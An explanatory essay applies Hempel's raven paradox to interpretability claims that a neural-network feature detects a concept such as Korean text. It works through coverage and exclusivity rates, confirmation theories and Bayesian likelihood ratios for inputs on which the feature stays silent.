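# The raven paradox and claims that a neuron or feature detects a concept

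## What a detector claim says, and what the raven paradox is

The raven paradox is a puzzle about evidence. Hempel (1945), in *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (I.)*, showed that two principles that seem harmless together imply the odd conclusion that a red pencil is evidence that all ravens are black. Philosophers have argued about the paradox ever since, and it also arises in interpretability, the study of the inside of neural networks. Interpretability researchers often report that some component of a network "fires on" Korean text or the Golden Gate Bridge. Such a report is a general claim about an unlimited number of inputs, but it rests on a finite number of observations, and in most of the observations anyone could make, the component is inactive.

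### Features and firing

A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers on the way to its output. For a language model, the input is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). A *feature* is anything in the network that yields one number per input, called the feature's *activation*. The simplest feature is a single neuron. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) counts any scalar function of the input as a unit. This broad definition is useful because many of the units people now study are directions, which are weighted combinations of many neurons.

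Researchers moved from single neurons to directions because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages with which a browser asks for a web page) and Korean text. Anyone who saw only its Korean examples would give it the wrong name. Bricken and colleagues addressed this with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a few active features out of many. An encoder maps the activations to a longer list of numbers, one for each feature, and a decoder approximately rebuilds the original activations from that list. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilding and the total activation in the list, and the second penalty pushes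 most entries to zero. In the run that Bricken and colleagues examined most closely, 512 neurons gave 4,096 features.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did the same with Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, and went up to 34 million features. On an average token, fewer than 300 of them had an activation above zero, which is less than one in 100,000. Such a feature is typically inactive, so a claim about when it fires also implies that it stays inactive on a very large number of other tokens.

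A feature *fires* on an input when its activation is above a stated threshold, often zero, and is *silent* otherwise. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the tokens in the training data and 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. Arabic script made up only 25% of the tokens on which the feature was barely active, but 98% of those where its activation was above 5. So the claim "this feature fires only on Arabic script" is nearly true or plainly false depending on the threshold. Raising the threshold can also make the feature silent on some Arabic tokens, and it can't make the feature fire on any new ones.

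To label a feature, a researcher usually runs a large body of text through the model, records the feature's activation on each token, and reads the passages where the activation is highest. Templeton and colleagues show examples from the 20 texts that activate each feature most strongly. If the passages all mention the Golden Gate Bridge, the researcher calls it the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Nobody can do this by hand for millions of features, so language models now do much of the reading. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features, has a page for a feature of the model Llama-3.1-8B with the label "various forms of the Arabic script". A small OpenAI model, gpt-4o-mini, wrote that label, and the page's dashboard draws on 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about three million tokens.

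This procedure uses only examples on which the feature fires, so it can't show which examples of the concept the feature misses, as Tian, Tian and Hu point out in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025). A feature whose top examples are all harmful requests may still not fire on many other harmful requests.

### Two claims in one sentence

"This feature fires on Korean text" can mean two things. A *concept input* is any input that contains the concept, which here is any Korean text. The *coverage claim* is that the feature fires on every concept input, so if the text is Korean, the feature fires. The *exclusivity claim* is that the feature fires only on concept inputs, so if the feature fires, the text is Korean. Neither claim implies the other. A feature that fires on every text satisfies the coverage claim but not the exclusivity claim, while one that fires only on a single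 Korean headline satisfies exclusivity but not coverage. The *detector claim* is that both hold, so the feature fires if and only if the text is Korean.

People switch between these readings in conversation, and it is often impossible to tell from a short label which one the writer meant. Researchers who define their terms, however, tend to choose the two-way reading. For example, *Position* (2025), which argues for using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, defines an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept.

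Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, make the claim fully explicit. They treat the meaning of an explanation as a set of strings. "Years between 2000 and 2003" stands for "2000", "2001" and so on, along with an endless supply of paraphrases such as "the year before 2002". Write *E* for that set, *a*(*q*) for the activation of the neuron on input *q*, and *Q* for the test inputs. The explanation is then the claim that, for every *q* in *Q*,

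$$a(q) > 0 \text{ if and only if } q \in E.$$

Nobody can test every string in an infinite set, so *Q* contains a finite stand-in for *E* and some strings outside *E*. The paper's example uses the four years plus "pizza" and "$5.75".

The claim can fail in two ways. If the neuron does not fire on "2001", that is a *missed case*, which Huang and colleagues count as a Type I error. If it fires on "pizza", that is a *false alarm*, their Type II error. Their audit of explanations written by GPT-4 found many of both, even among the highest-scoring explanations. If the neuron does not fire on "pizza", the claim's prediction is correct, and the definition does not rank this below firing on "2001". The raven paradox bears on a separate question, whether the two results should count equally as evidence for the claim.

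### Four rates and a clash of names

An "if and only if" without exceptions is a very strict standard for anything learned in training, so researchers measure how nearly each half of the claim holds. They need four quantities to do this.

- The *coverage rate* is the share of concept inputs on which the feature fires.
- The *exclusivity rate* is the share of firings that fall on concept inputs.
- The *false-alarm rate* is the share of inputs without the concept on which the feature fires.
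- The *prevalence* is the share of all inputs that contain the concept.

Oikarinen and colleagues use a toy case to show why neither the exclusivity rate nor the coverage rate is enough alone. Six images show a dog, a cat, a second dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron fires on the first three, and the right explanation is "pet". The explanation "animal" has a perfect exclusivity rate, because every firing falls on an animal, but its coverage rate is only a half. With "dog", the coverage rate is perfect but the exclusivity rate is two thirds. The false-alarm rate for "dog" is one in four, because the neuron fires on the cat, which is one of the four images without a dog.

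The exclusivity rate and the false-alarm rate both go wrong when the feature fires in the wrong place, but they divide by different totals, and for a rare concept the difference is very large. Bayes' theorem connects them:

$$\text{exclusivity} = \frac{\text{prevalence} \times \text{coverage}}{\text{prevalence} \times \text{coverage} + (1 - \text{prevalence}) \times \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

Suppose a concept occurs in one input in 1,000 and the feature always fires when it does. If the feature also fires on one in 1,000 of the inputs without the concept, about half of its firings are wrong.

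These numbers mostly appear in the literature as *precision* and *recall*, terms from the evaluation of classifiers. Precision is the share of positive predictions that are right, and recall is the share of real positives that are predicted. The terms can badly mislead a reader who doesn't know what is being used to predict what. Huang and colleagues use the explanation to predict when the neuron fires. Their precision is therefore the share of strings fitting the explanation on which the neuron fires, which is the coverage rate, and their recall is the exclusivity rate. Oikarinen and colleagues follow the same convention.

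Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, use the terms the other way round. They test sparse autoencoders on synthetic data built from known concepts, and they treat each learned feature as a classifier for the true concept it matches best. Precision is then the exclusivity rate, and recall is the coverage rate. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines recall the same way for a group of features, as the probability that at least one selected feature fires, given that the concept is present.

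The terms *sensitivity* and *specificity* can also cause confusion, because Bricken and colleagues, and later Templeton and colleagues, don't use *specificity* in its medical sense. Their sensitivity is the coverage rate, as in medicine. Their specificity is the exclusivity rate, or how reliably the concept is present when the feature is on. In medical statistics, specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative, which corresponds to one minus the false-alarm rate. When a concept is rare, specificity in the medical sense can be above 99.9% even if half the firings are wrong.

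| Work | Name for the coverage rate | Name for the exclusivity rate |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | precision | recall |
| Oikarinen and colleagues | precision | recall |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | recall | precision |
| Bricken and colleagues | sensitivity | specificity |
| Templeton and colleagues | sensitivity | specificity |

Each convention is internally consistent, but readers can't interpret "a precision of 0.9" without knowing whether activation is used to predict the concept or the reverse. The names "coverage" and "exclusivity" avoid this problem.

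### The ravens

The paradox takes four steps.

The raven paradox starts with a remark that the French philosopher Jean Nicod made in 1924. For a law of the form "All A are B", an A that is B counts in the law's favour, and an A that is not B counts against it. This rule is called *Nicod's criterion*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) quotes the remark as the root of this approach to confirmation. A black raven confirms that all ravens are black, and a white raven disconfirms it. Hempel added that anything that is not A is neutral. On that view, a white shoe has no bearing on whether all ravens are black, as most people would expect.

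The second step is contraposition. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "Whatever is not black is not a raven". But by Nicod's criterion, a white shoe confirms the second sentence, because it is neither black nor a raven, and is neutral towards the first. A black raven confirms the first and is neutral towards the second. Hempel added a third equivalent wording, "Whatever is a raven and not black both is and is not a raven". By Nicod's criterion nothing could ever confirm this one, since nothing can both be and not be a raven.

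Hempel found this dependence on wording unacceptable, so his third step was the *equivalence condition*, under which whatever confirms a statement also confirms every logically equivalent statement. His main argument for it is that scientists deduce predictions from laws, and in a deduction they freely replace one wording with an equivalent one. Without the condition, a scientist could have good grounds for a prediction under one wording of a law and no grounds for the same prediction under an equivalent wording.

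In the fourth step, the white shoe confirms "Whatever is not black is not a raven", which is equivalent to "All ravens are black", so the shoe also confirms that all ravens are black. Hempel's own examples were a red pencil, a green leaf and a yellow cow. He also used another equivalent wording to show that any non-raven, whatever its colour, confirms that all ravens are black. The derivation needs only the positive half of Nicod's criterion, which covers things that are both A and B, and it must drop the clause that made non-ravens neutral. Nelson Goodman later wrote of the "prospects for indoor ornithology", since the conclusion implies that we can gather evidence about ravens without going outside. Hempel accepted the conclusion, while others have rejected one of the premises or argued that the shoe does support the claim about ravens, but only very slightly.

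The paradox also arises for features. The coverage claim "All Korean text makes this feature fire" has the contrapositive "Any text that does not make this feature fire is not Korean". An English recipe for lemon cake does not make the feature fire and is not Korean. By the same four steps, the recipe confirms the claim that the feature fires on all Korean text.

This case is harder to dismiss than the shoe, because such inputs make up most of an interpretability researcher's data. When a researcher runs a feature over three million tokens of random text, the concept is absent and the feature silent on nearly all of them, and the researcher has to decide how much those tokens count as evidence. If every silent input counts fully, almost any feature that rarely fires will score very well under almost any label for a rare concept. But if silent inputs count for nothing, it is hard to see what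 could ever support the exclusivity claim, which is that the feature stays silent on everything except the concept.

### A feature for Korean text

Suppose that in a large body of text, one input in 1,000 is Korean, and one in 1,000 of the non-Korean inputs is Japanese. A certain feature fires on 90% of the Korean inputs. The coverage claim is already false because the feature misses the other 10%, so we test the weaker claim that it fires on 90% of Korean text and on nothing else. A *rival claim* is a different account of what the feature fires on that also fits the evidence so far. Here, the rival claim is that the feature also fires on half of all Japanese text. This is not far-fetched, since Bricken and colleagues found a neuron in their small model that responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

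Suppose that 1,000 of a million inputs are Korean and 999 are Japanese. On both accounts, the feature fires on 900 of the Korean inputs. It fires on none of the Japanese inputs on the first account, and on about 500 of them on the rival account. A false-alarm rate of only about one in 2,000 non-Korean inputs would thus lower the exclusivity rate from 100% to about 64%. The other 998,001 inputs, including the cake recipe, are neither Korean nor Japanese, and on both accounts the feature fires on none of them.

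## Which observations count as instances of a detector claim

The 998,001 inputs that are neither Korean nor Japanese count as evidence about the feature only if they are instances of the claim in some sense. Whether they are depends on which half of the claim we ask about and what counts as an instance.

### The four cells

An input is either Korean or not, and the feature either fires on it or is silent, so a test has four possible results. A Korean headline on which the feature fires is a *hit*. A Korean poem on which it is silent is a *missed case*. A Japanese menu on which it fires is a *false alarm*, and a cake recipe on which it is silent is a *correct silence*. Hempel sorted objects the same way, by whether they are ravens and whether they are black.

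Under Nicod's criterion, only things that fit the subject of a generalization can confirm or disconfirm it. The subject of the coverage claim, "All Korean inputs make the feature fire," is Korean inputs, so hits confirm it, misses disconfirm it, and non-Korean inputs are neutral. Hits also confirm the exclusivity claim, "All inputs that make the feature fire are Korean," but false alarms disconfirm it, and inputs that don't make the feature fire are neutral.

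The detector claim, that the feature fires if and only if the input is Korean, does not have the form "All A are B". We can give it that form by calling an input *matched* if it is Korean and the feature fires, or if it is not Korean and the feature does not fire. The claim is then "All inputs are matched", and a non-Korean input on which the feature does not fire is as good an instance of it as a Korean input on which the feature fires.

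| Result | Coverage claim | Exclusivity claim | Detector claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | confirms | confirms | confirms |
| Missed case | disconfirms | neutral | disconfirms |
| False alarm | neutral | disconfirms | disconfirms |
| Correct silence | neutral | neutral | confirms |

Under the equivalence condition, no entry in this table is neutral. A correct silence confirms the coverage claim through its contrapositive, as the cake recipe did. It also confirms the exclusivity claim, because it is an instance of the equivalent claim "All non-Korean inputs leave the feature silent".

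The other two neutral entries need a stranger rewording, modelled on one of Hempel's. The coverage claim is equivalent to "Every input is either non-Korean or makes the feature fire". The Japanese menu, a false alarm, fits that description, so it confirms the claim that the feature fires on all Korean text. Similarly, the exclusivity claim is equivalent to "Every input is either Korean or leaves the feature silent", so a missed case confirms it. *A Note on the Paradoxes of Confirmation* points out the difficulty this makes for the ordinary idea of an instance. A black non-raven is an instance of this third kind of wording but not of the other two, although all three express the same hypothesis.

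### Hempel's satisfaction criterion

*Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (II.)* (Hempel, 1945) proposes the *satisfaction criterion* to avoid the dependence on wording. The criterion uses the *development* of a hypothesis for a set of objects, which is what the hypothesis would amount to if only those objects existed. For "Everybody likes somebody" and two people, *e* and *f*, the development is "*e* likes *e* or *f*, and *f* likes *e* or *f*". A report directly confirms a hypothesis if it entails the hypothesis's development for the objects mentioned in the report. It also confirms anything that follows logically from hypotheses it directly confirms.

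Write *K*(*a*) for "input *a* is Korean" and *F*(*a*) for "the feature fires on *a*". For a single input, the three developments are

$$\text{coverage: } K(a) \rightarrow F(a) \qquad \text{exclusivity: } F(a) \rightarrow K(a) \qquad \text{detector: } K(a) \leftrightarrow F(a)$$

In the logic Hempel used, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. So "*a* is not Korean" entails the coverage development, whatever the feature does, and "the feature is silent on *a*" entails the exclusivity development, whatever the text is about. The satisfaction criterion therefore gives the same results as Nicod's criterion with the equivalence condition added. Every "neutral" in the table becomes "confirms", and the other entries stay the same.

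Under these verdicts, someone could confirm the coverage claim by reading English recipes and never running the network, because it is enough to know that the recipes aren't Korean. They could also confirm the exclusivity claim from a log showing that the feature didn't fire, without looking at any of the texts. A feature that never fires would satisfy the exclusivity claim on every input, and it would equally satisfy the claim that it fires only on Japanese or only on HTTP requests.

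Fitelson (2006), in *The Paradox of Confirmation*, attributes to Hempel and Goodman an argument that explains where the support comes from. If our only evidence is one object that is not a raven, that object supports "Nothing is a raven", which entails that all ravens are black. Likewise, the recipe supports the coverage claim by supporting "No text is Korean". We already know that some text is Korean, and Hempel thought the result seems paradoxical because we bring in background knowledge of this kind.

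Hempel considered two ways of excluding the unwanted instances and rejected both. One was to add an existence clause, so that the raven hypothesis would also imply that there are ravens. He objected that the hypothesis and its contrapositive would then no longer be equivalent, though scientists treat them as interchangeable. The clause has some appeal for the exclusivity claim, since "it fires only on Korean text" usually suggests that the feature does fire on some Korean text. Adding it would make the claim false of a feature that never fires. But a single firing on Korean text satisfies the clause, and a report of that firing and a million inputs on which the feature did not fire would still confirm the claim.

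The other way was to state a field of application, so that only ravens could confirm a claim about ravens. Hempel's counterexample was the law that all sodium salts burn yellow. A chemist who holds an unknown substance in a flame and sees no yellow concludes that it contains no sodium salt, so the law is useful for things that aren't sodium salts. Similarly, if a monitoring system passes a message because a feature for harmful requests doesn't fire, it relies on the coverage claim to infer that the message contains no harmful request. I think Hempel is right, and that a coverage claim also has consequences for inputs that lack the concept, though this leaves open how much we learn from any one of them.

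### How far the two-way claim removes the paradox

The detector claim avoids the worst of these results. Neither "*a* is not Korean" nor "the feature does not fire on *a*" alone entails its development, so a researcher has to both read the text and run the network to establish an instance. A missed case or a false alarm refutes the claim.

A neuron or feature that stays inactive when the concept is absent still confirms the detector claim, and this isn't odd. Compare the claim that a thing is a raven if and only if it is black. A lump of coal refutes this claim, so checking the colour of furniture is a good way to test it, and a white shoe would be an ordinary successful test. The raven hypothesis seems paradoxical because it seems to be about ravens only, whereas a detector claim is explicitly about every input.

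The paradox returns if a correct silence, such as the one on the cake recipe, also confirms the coverage claim. Hempel accepted the *consequence condition*, under which evidence that confirms a hypothesis confirms everything that follows from it. The coverage claim follows from the detector claim, so the cake recipe would confirm it too. According to Fitelson and Hawthorne, in *How Bayesian Confirmation Theory Handles the Paradox of the Ravens*, Goodman, Quine and the early Carnap also relied on this condition, but Bayesians, who treat confirmation as a rise in probability, reject it.

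A small example shows why they do. Suppose that exactly one of these accounts of the feature is true, and that each has a probability of one third:

- **Korean only:** it fires on all Korean text and nothing else.
- **Korean and Japanese:** it fires on all text in either language.
- **Headlines only:** it fires on Korean headlines and nothing else.

We now find that the feature is silent on a page of Japanese. That rules out "Korean and Japanese" and raises the probability of each of the other accounts to one half. The detector claim is true only on the "Korean only" account, so its probability rises from a third to a half. The coverage claim is true on both "Korean only" and "Korean and Japanese", so its probability falls from two thirds to a half. The silence therefore supports the detector claim but counts against the coverage claim, which is one of its two parts, although under the satisfaction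 criterion it confirms both.

So the two-way reading removes the paradox for the detector claim as a whole, but it doesn't justify saying that silence on unrelated text shows good coverage. It also doesn't settle how much each observation counts. Hempel distinguished whether evidence confirms a hypothesis from how strongly it does, and his criterion addresses only the first. It gives the same verdict on silence on a recipe and silence on a Japanese page, although only the Japanese page tests the rival claim that the feature also fires on Japanese. Even if each recipe is worth very little, there are so many that we can't dismiss them. Karmon (2026), in *Have Bayesians Solved the Paradox of the Ravens?*, argues that the tiny contributions of non-black non-ravens can add up to something substantial.

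### Quine: "non-Korean" is not a kind

Some philosophers would exclude the recipe altogether. Quine (1969) did so by restricting which predicates can take part in confirmation by instances, an idea he borrowed from another puzzle, due to Goodman. In the version in Sprenger's *The Paradoxes of Confirmation* (2020), an object is *grue* if it is green and has been observed by now, or if it is blue and is not observed until later. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. By both Nicod's criterion and Hempel's, these emeralds confirm "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" alike, yet the two hypotheses predict different colours for the next emerald. Goodman called a predicate *projectible* if its instances support generalisations. "Green" is projectible and "grue" is not.

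On Quine's view, a predicate can be projectible while its complement, the predicate that covers everything else, is not. A black raven supports "All ravens are black", and through it the contrapositive, "All non-black things are non-ravens", because both "raven" and "black" are projectible. "Non-black" and "non-raven" are not, so a white shoe supports neither sentence. As Fitelson explains it, this is because non-black things are not similar enough to one another to form a natural kind. *On the Equivalence of Goodman’s and Hempel’s Paradoxes* argues that any adequate solution to either paradox yields an equally adequate solution to the other. It also reports that Hempel eventually conceded that no adequate theory of confirmation could rest on the form of sentences alone.

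For the Korean-text feature, Quine's restriction seems sensible at first. "Non-Korean text" includes cake recipes, Python code, Arabic poetry and Japanese menus. If the feature doesn't activate on a thousand cake recipes, we can expect it not to activate on the next one, but we have learned very little about whether it activates on Japanese menus.

The restriction works less well when the concept is itself a complement. If someone claims that a feature detects non-English text, the obvious instances are Korean, Arabic and Japanese passages on which it fires, but a strict ban on complements would exclude them all. A neuron might well respond to "years between 2000 and 2003" too, though a naturalist would not recognise that as a kind. According to the course handout *Natural kinds* (2016), Quine trusted our sense of kinds because creatures that sorted things badly made worse predictions and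 died out. This evolutionary argument gives no reason to expect a network's features to follow the same divisions. The two probably overlap somewhat, because the network learned from text that people wrote, but how much is an empirical question.

Applying Quine's rule to a detector claim is also circular. Both halves of the claim use the predicate "makes the feature fire", and the inputs that fit it form a kind only if the feature responds to one sort of thing. The neuron that responds to both HTTP requests and Korean text fails this condition. Under Quine's rule, we would have to know that a feature is not like that neuron before any hit could count, but that is what we run the test to find out.

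Even well-behaved predicates can fail. The statistician I. J. Good invented a case, which both Fitelson and Sprenger retell, in which a black raven is evidence against the hypothesis that all ravens are black. It carries over to features easily. Suppose we know that one of two accounts is true of a large body of text:

- **Narrow:** the feature fires on 100 Korean inputs and is silent on a million others.
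- **Leaky:** the feature fires on 1,000 Korean inputs and one Japanese input, and is silent on a million others.

Suppose we draw one input at random and get a hit. The hit is a direct instance of the exclusivity claim, which is true on the narrow account and false on the leaky one. But a hit is about ten times as likely on the leaky account, so it makes the exclusivity claim less probable. No restriction on predicates will fix this, because the problem does not involve complements or unnatural kinds.

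I think the part of Quine's proposal that holds up is the advice not to treat "everything else" as one class. If a feature doesn't activate on recipes, that supports a claim about recipes, but a claim about Japanese text has to be tested on Japanese text.

### Goodman and Scheffler: instances that count against a rival

Nelson Goodman and Israel Scheffler restricted the evidence instead of the predicates. On their view, evidence *selectively* confirms a hypothesis if it confirms the hypothesis and counts against a contrary one. For "All ravens are black", the contrary is "All ravens are not black". A black raven fits the hypothesis and violates the contrary, while a white shoe fits both.

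The contrary of the coverage claim is that no Korean text makes the feature fire. A hit violates this contrary, but the cake recipe and the Japanese menu do not, so neither of them selectively confirms the coverage claim. The contrary of the exclusivity claim is that whenever the feature fires, the input is not Korean text. Silent inputs can't violate that contrary either. Selective confirmation therefore restores the "neutral" entries for both halves of the claim, and so restores the common-sense verdicts.

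But it also brings back the dependence on wording. If we phrase the exclusivity claim as "The feature is silent on all non-Korean text", the contrary becomes "The feature fires on all non-Korean text". The cake recipe violates that contrary, so the recipe now counts. This matters because people use both phrasings for features, often in the same paragraph.

Selective confirmation also depends on which contrary of the hypothesis is chosen. Peden (2019), in *A Conciliatory Answer to the Paradox of the Ravens*, observes that "Just 1% of non-black things are non-ravens" is also incompatible with what we would expect if all ravens are black, and that a large sample of white shoes and green leaves counts against it. For features, a comparable rival is that only 1% of the inputs on which the feature does not fire are non-Korean. A thousand recipes on which it does not fire count strongly against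 that rival, so they selectively confirm the coverage claim. Vincent (1975), in *Selective confirmation and the Ravens*, defines selective confirmation differently, requiring the evidence to disconfirm every contrary of the hypothesis, given the evidence. That seems too strict for features. A Korean hit does not disconfirm the claim that the feature also fires on half of all Japanese text, so it would not selectively confirm the detector claim.

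I would still test the claim against a rival, but not against its official contrary, "No Korean text makes the feature fire." The first hit refutes that contrary, so later hits can't test it further. The rivals worth testing are the ones that still fit the data, such as the claim that the feature also fires on Japanese. A Japanese page that doesn't make the feature fire is selective evidence against that rival. A recipe in neither language that doesn't make it fire is not, although both observations belong in the same cell of the table, for non-Korean text and no firing.

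### From laws to rates

In his own answer to the paradox, Peden calls evidence for "All X are Y" *predictive* if it confirms the generalisation and also supports the prediction that an unknown X will be Y. Seeing a white shoe doesn't help predict the colour of an unseen raven. Similarly, the feature's silence on a recipe gives no reason to expect it to fire on the next Korean text, so that silence doesn't predictively confirm the coverage claim. It may still give a reason to expect silence on the next English text. Predictive confirmation violates the equivalence condition, which Peden accepts because equivalent sentences can lead to different predictions.

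He also notes that the paradox does not arise for statistical generalisations, because they have no equivalent contrapositive. This point matters more for interpretability because nearly all real claims about features are statistical, such as the claim that the Korean-text feature fires on 90% of Korean inputs.

The table shows how contraposition fails by comparing four features on the same million inputs, of which 1,000 are Korean. Each half of the claim has two rates, one for the original wording and one for the contrapositive. The last column gives the share of all inputs that are matched, which expresses the detector claim as a single rate.

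| Feature | Korean inputs on which it fires (coverage rate) | Silent inputs that are non-Korean | Firings that are on Korean (exclusivity rate) | Non-Korean inputs on which it is silent | Matched inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires on 90% of Korean text only | 90% | 99.99% | 100% | 100% | 99.99% |
| Fires on 90% of Korean and half of Japanese text | 90% | 99.99% | 64% | 99.95% | 99.94% |
| Fires on 10% of Korean text only | 10% | 99.91% | 100% | 100% | 99.91% |
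| Never fires | 0% | 99.90% | undefined | 100% | 99.90% |

If a coverage rate is exactly 100%, no silent input is Korean, and the two wordings agree. Below 100%, they can give different figures. From the top row to the bottom, the coverage rate drops from 90% to zero, but the share of silent inputs that are non-Korean drops by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so someone who measured the contrapositive would hardly notice that the feature had stopped firing on Korean inputs.

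The cake recipe is not an instance of either the coverage rate, which is a share of Korean inputs, or the exclusivity rate, which is a share of firings. It does count toward the false-alarm rate, which is a share of non-Korean inputs, and the false-alarm rate helps determine the exclusivity rate through Bayes' theorem. When the claim is about rates, silence on non-Korean text therefore bears on exclusivity but gives no direct evidence about coverage.

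The share of matched inputs is less helpful. A correct silence is again a direct instance, as it was for the two-way law, so a feature that never fires scores 99.9%, with 999,000 correct silences and 1,000 missed cases. A single missed case would have refuted the two-way law for that feature.

Hempel's satisfaction criterion can't settle this. He defined it for a language with "all", "some" and the usual connectives but no sign for identity, so the language can't express "exactly two", let alone "90%". Also, no finite report entails or contradicts a claim about 90% of an unlimited supply of Korean text, so whether a hit or a miss supports the claim depends on the rival claim. A miss counts against the 90% claim if the rival is that the feature fires on only half of Korean text, but counts in its favour if the rival is that the feature fires on all Korean text, because the miss refutes that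 rival.

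## How much a silent input is worth

Whether an observation supports a claim, and how strongly, depends on the rival claim. Bayesians measure the strength with a *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. The observation supports the claim if the ratio is above 1 and the rival if it is below 1. Multiplying the prior odds of the claim against the rival by this ratio gives the new odds. If the claim and the rival each start at 50%, an observation with a ratio of 3 makes the claim three times as probable as the rival, which raises it to 75%.

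### One silent input and many

The claim about the Korean-text feature is that it fires on 90% of Korean text and on nothing else. The rival is that it also fires on half of all Japanese text. Suppose we draw one non-Korean input at random and run the network on it without reading the text, and the feature is silent. If the claim is true, silence was certain. If the rival is true, there was a one-in-1,000 chance that the input was Japanese, and a one-in-two chance that the feature would then fire. The likelihood ratio is

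$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.001 \times 0.5} = \frac{1}{1 - 0.0005} \approx 1.0005.$$

Someone who began with 50% confidence in the claim should now have 50.0125%. In general, if the false-alarm rate is zero under the claim and *f* under the rival, one silent input has a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − *f*). The prevalence of Korean doesn't affect this ratio, because the chance of drawing a non-Korean input is the same under both and cancels out.

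If the draws are independent, the ratios multiply, so *n* silent inputs in a row have a ratio of about $e^{fn}$. A thousand of them give a ratio of about 1.65, which raises someone's confidence in the claim from 50% to 62%. That is weak evidence, because a run of 1,000 silent inputs would still occur 61% of the time if the rival were true. A ratio of 20, which would raise confidence from 50% to about 95%, requires about 5,990 silent inputs.

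Only about six of those 5,990 inputs would be Japanese, and all the weight comes from them. If we read an input and it turns out to be an English recipe for lemon cake, its ratio is exactly 1, because both accounts predict silence on it. The figure of 1.0005 is an average over inputs we haven't read, including a few Japanese ones that are worth a good deal and nearly 6,000 others that are worth nothing.

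### Why a tiny false-alarm rate still matters

If the rival hypothesis is true, the feature is silent on 99.95% of non-Korean inputs, a false-alarm rate of one in 2,000. But Korean text is so rare that only about 64% of the feature's firings are on Korean.

Milder rivals take more silent inputs to rule out. Each rival's false-alarm rate in the table follows from its exclusivity rate by Bayes' theorem, assuming a prevalence of one in 1,000 and a coverage rate of 90%.

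| Exclusivity rate if the rival is true | Rival's false-alarm rate | Silent non-Korean inputs for a ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 64% | 1 in 2,000 | 5,990 |
| 95% | 1 in 21,000 | about 63,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 110,000 | about 329,000 |

If each prompt counts as one input, the 24,576 prompts behind a Neuronpedia dashboard would be enough for the first row but not the other two. If Korean were ten times rarer, the last two rows would need ten times as many inputs. Silent random inputs can therefore establish high exclusivity for a rare concept, but only in very large numbers.

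### The standard Bayesian answer to the ravens

Bayesians hold that a white shoe does confirm that all ravens are black, but by so little that we mistake the amount for nothing. They have given much the same account since 1940, when Hosiasson-Lindenbaum proposed axioms for a numerical degree of confirmation in *On confirmation*. As far as Vranas (2003) could establish in *Hempel's Raven Paradox*, she was also the first to formulate the paradox in print, and she credited it to Hempel. *The Raven Paradox* (2025) calls the Bayesian answer the most widely accepted resolution, though no resolution has convinced everyone.

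The usual version makes three assumptions about an object drawn at random from the universe:

1. It is far more likely to be non-black than to be a raven.
2. Learning that all ravens are black would not change the probability that it is a raven.
3. Learning that all ravens are black would not change the probability that it is non-black.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one object in a million is a raven and half of all objects are non-black. Suppose also that if the hypothesis that all ravens are black is false, half of all ravens are black. The chance of drawing a black raven is then one in a million if the hypothesis is true and half that if it is false, so a black raven has a likelihood ratio of 2. The chance of drawing a non-black non-raven, such as a white shoe, is 0.5 if the hypothesis is true and 0.4999995 if it is false, because a few of the non-black objects would then be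 ravens. A white shoe therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.000001.

The shoe's ratio, 1/(1 − *g*), has the same form as the silent input's. Here *g* is the share of non-black things that would be ravens if the hypothesis were false. It takes the place of the feature's false-alarm rate, and it is tiny because there are so many non-black things.

### The independence assumptions

The first assumption is plainly true, but the other two are disputed. Vranas concentrates on the third and shows that it is sufficient and "for all practical purposes necessary" for the claim that a white shoe confirms to a minute degree. He found that hardly anyone had argued for it, and only one real argument, from James Woodward. Woodward argued that learning that all masses obey the inverse-square law should not change our estimate of how many masses there are. Vranas replies that anyone who doubts the assumption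 will doubt this too. He then tries a principle of indifference, which holds that two hypotheses should make an observation equally probable if neither gives more reason to expect it. This principle gives contradictory results when we divide up the possibilities in different ways.

Vranas is equally critical of the arguments against the assumption. Patrick Maher, for example, argued that a non-black object must be either a raven or a non-raven, and that because the hypothesis rules out non-black ravens, it should make non-black objects less probable. But that follows only if the hypothesis does not also make non-black non-ravens probable enough to compensate, and whether it does is the point in dispute. Vranas concludes that the two probabilities may be equal or different. A reasonable person could therefore take the white shoe as weak evidence for the hypothesis, weak evidence against it,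 or no evidence either way.

We can answer this question for features because we know more about where the numbers come from. The table restates each assumption for both halves of the detector claim.

| Assumption | Coverage claim: all Korean inputs make it fire | Exclusivity claim: all inputs that make it fire are Korean |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Non-black things vastly outnumber ravens | Silent inputs vastly outnumber Korean ones: true | Non-Korean inputs vastly outnumber firings: true |
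| 2. The hypothesis does not change the expected share of ravens | Share of Korean inputs: true | Share of firings: false |
| 3. The hypothesis does not change the expected share of non-black things | Share of silent inputs: false | Share of non-Korean inputs: true |

The pattern arises because the number of firings depends on what the feature does and prevalence does not. We can count the Korean inputs in a body of text before running the network. If the feature fires only on Korean text, we expect 900 firings in a million inputs. If it also fires on half of the Japanese text, we expect about 1,400.

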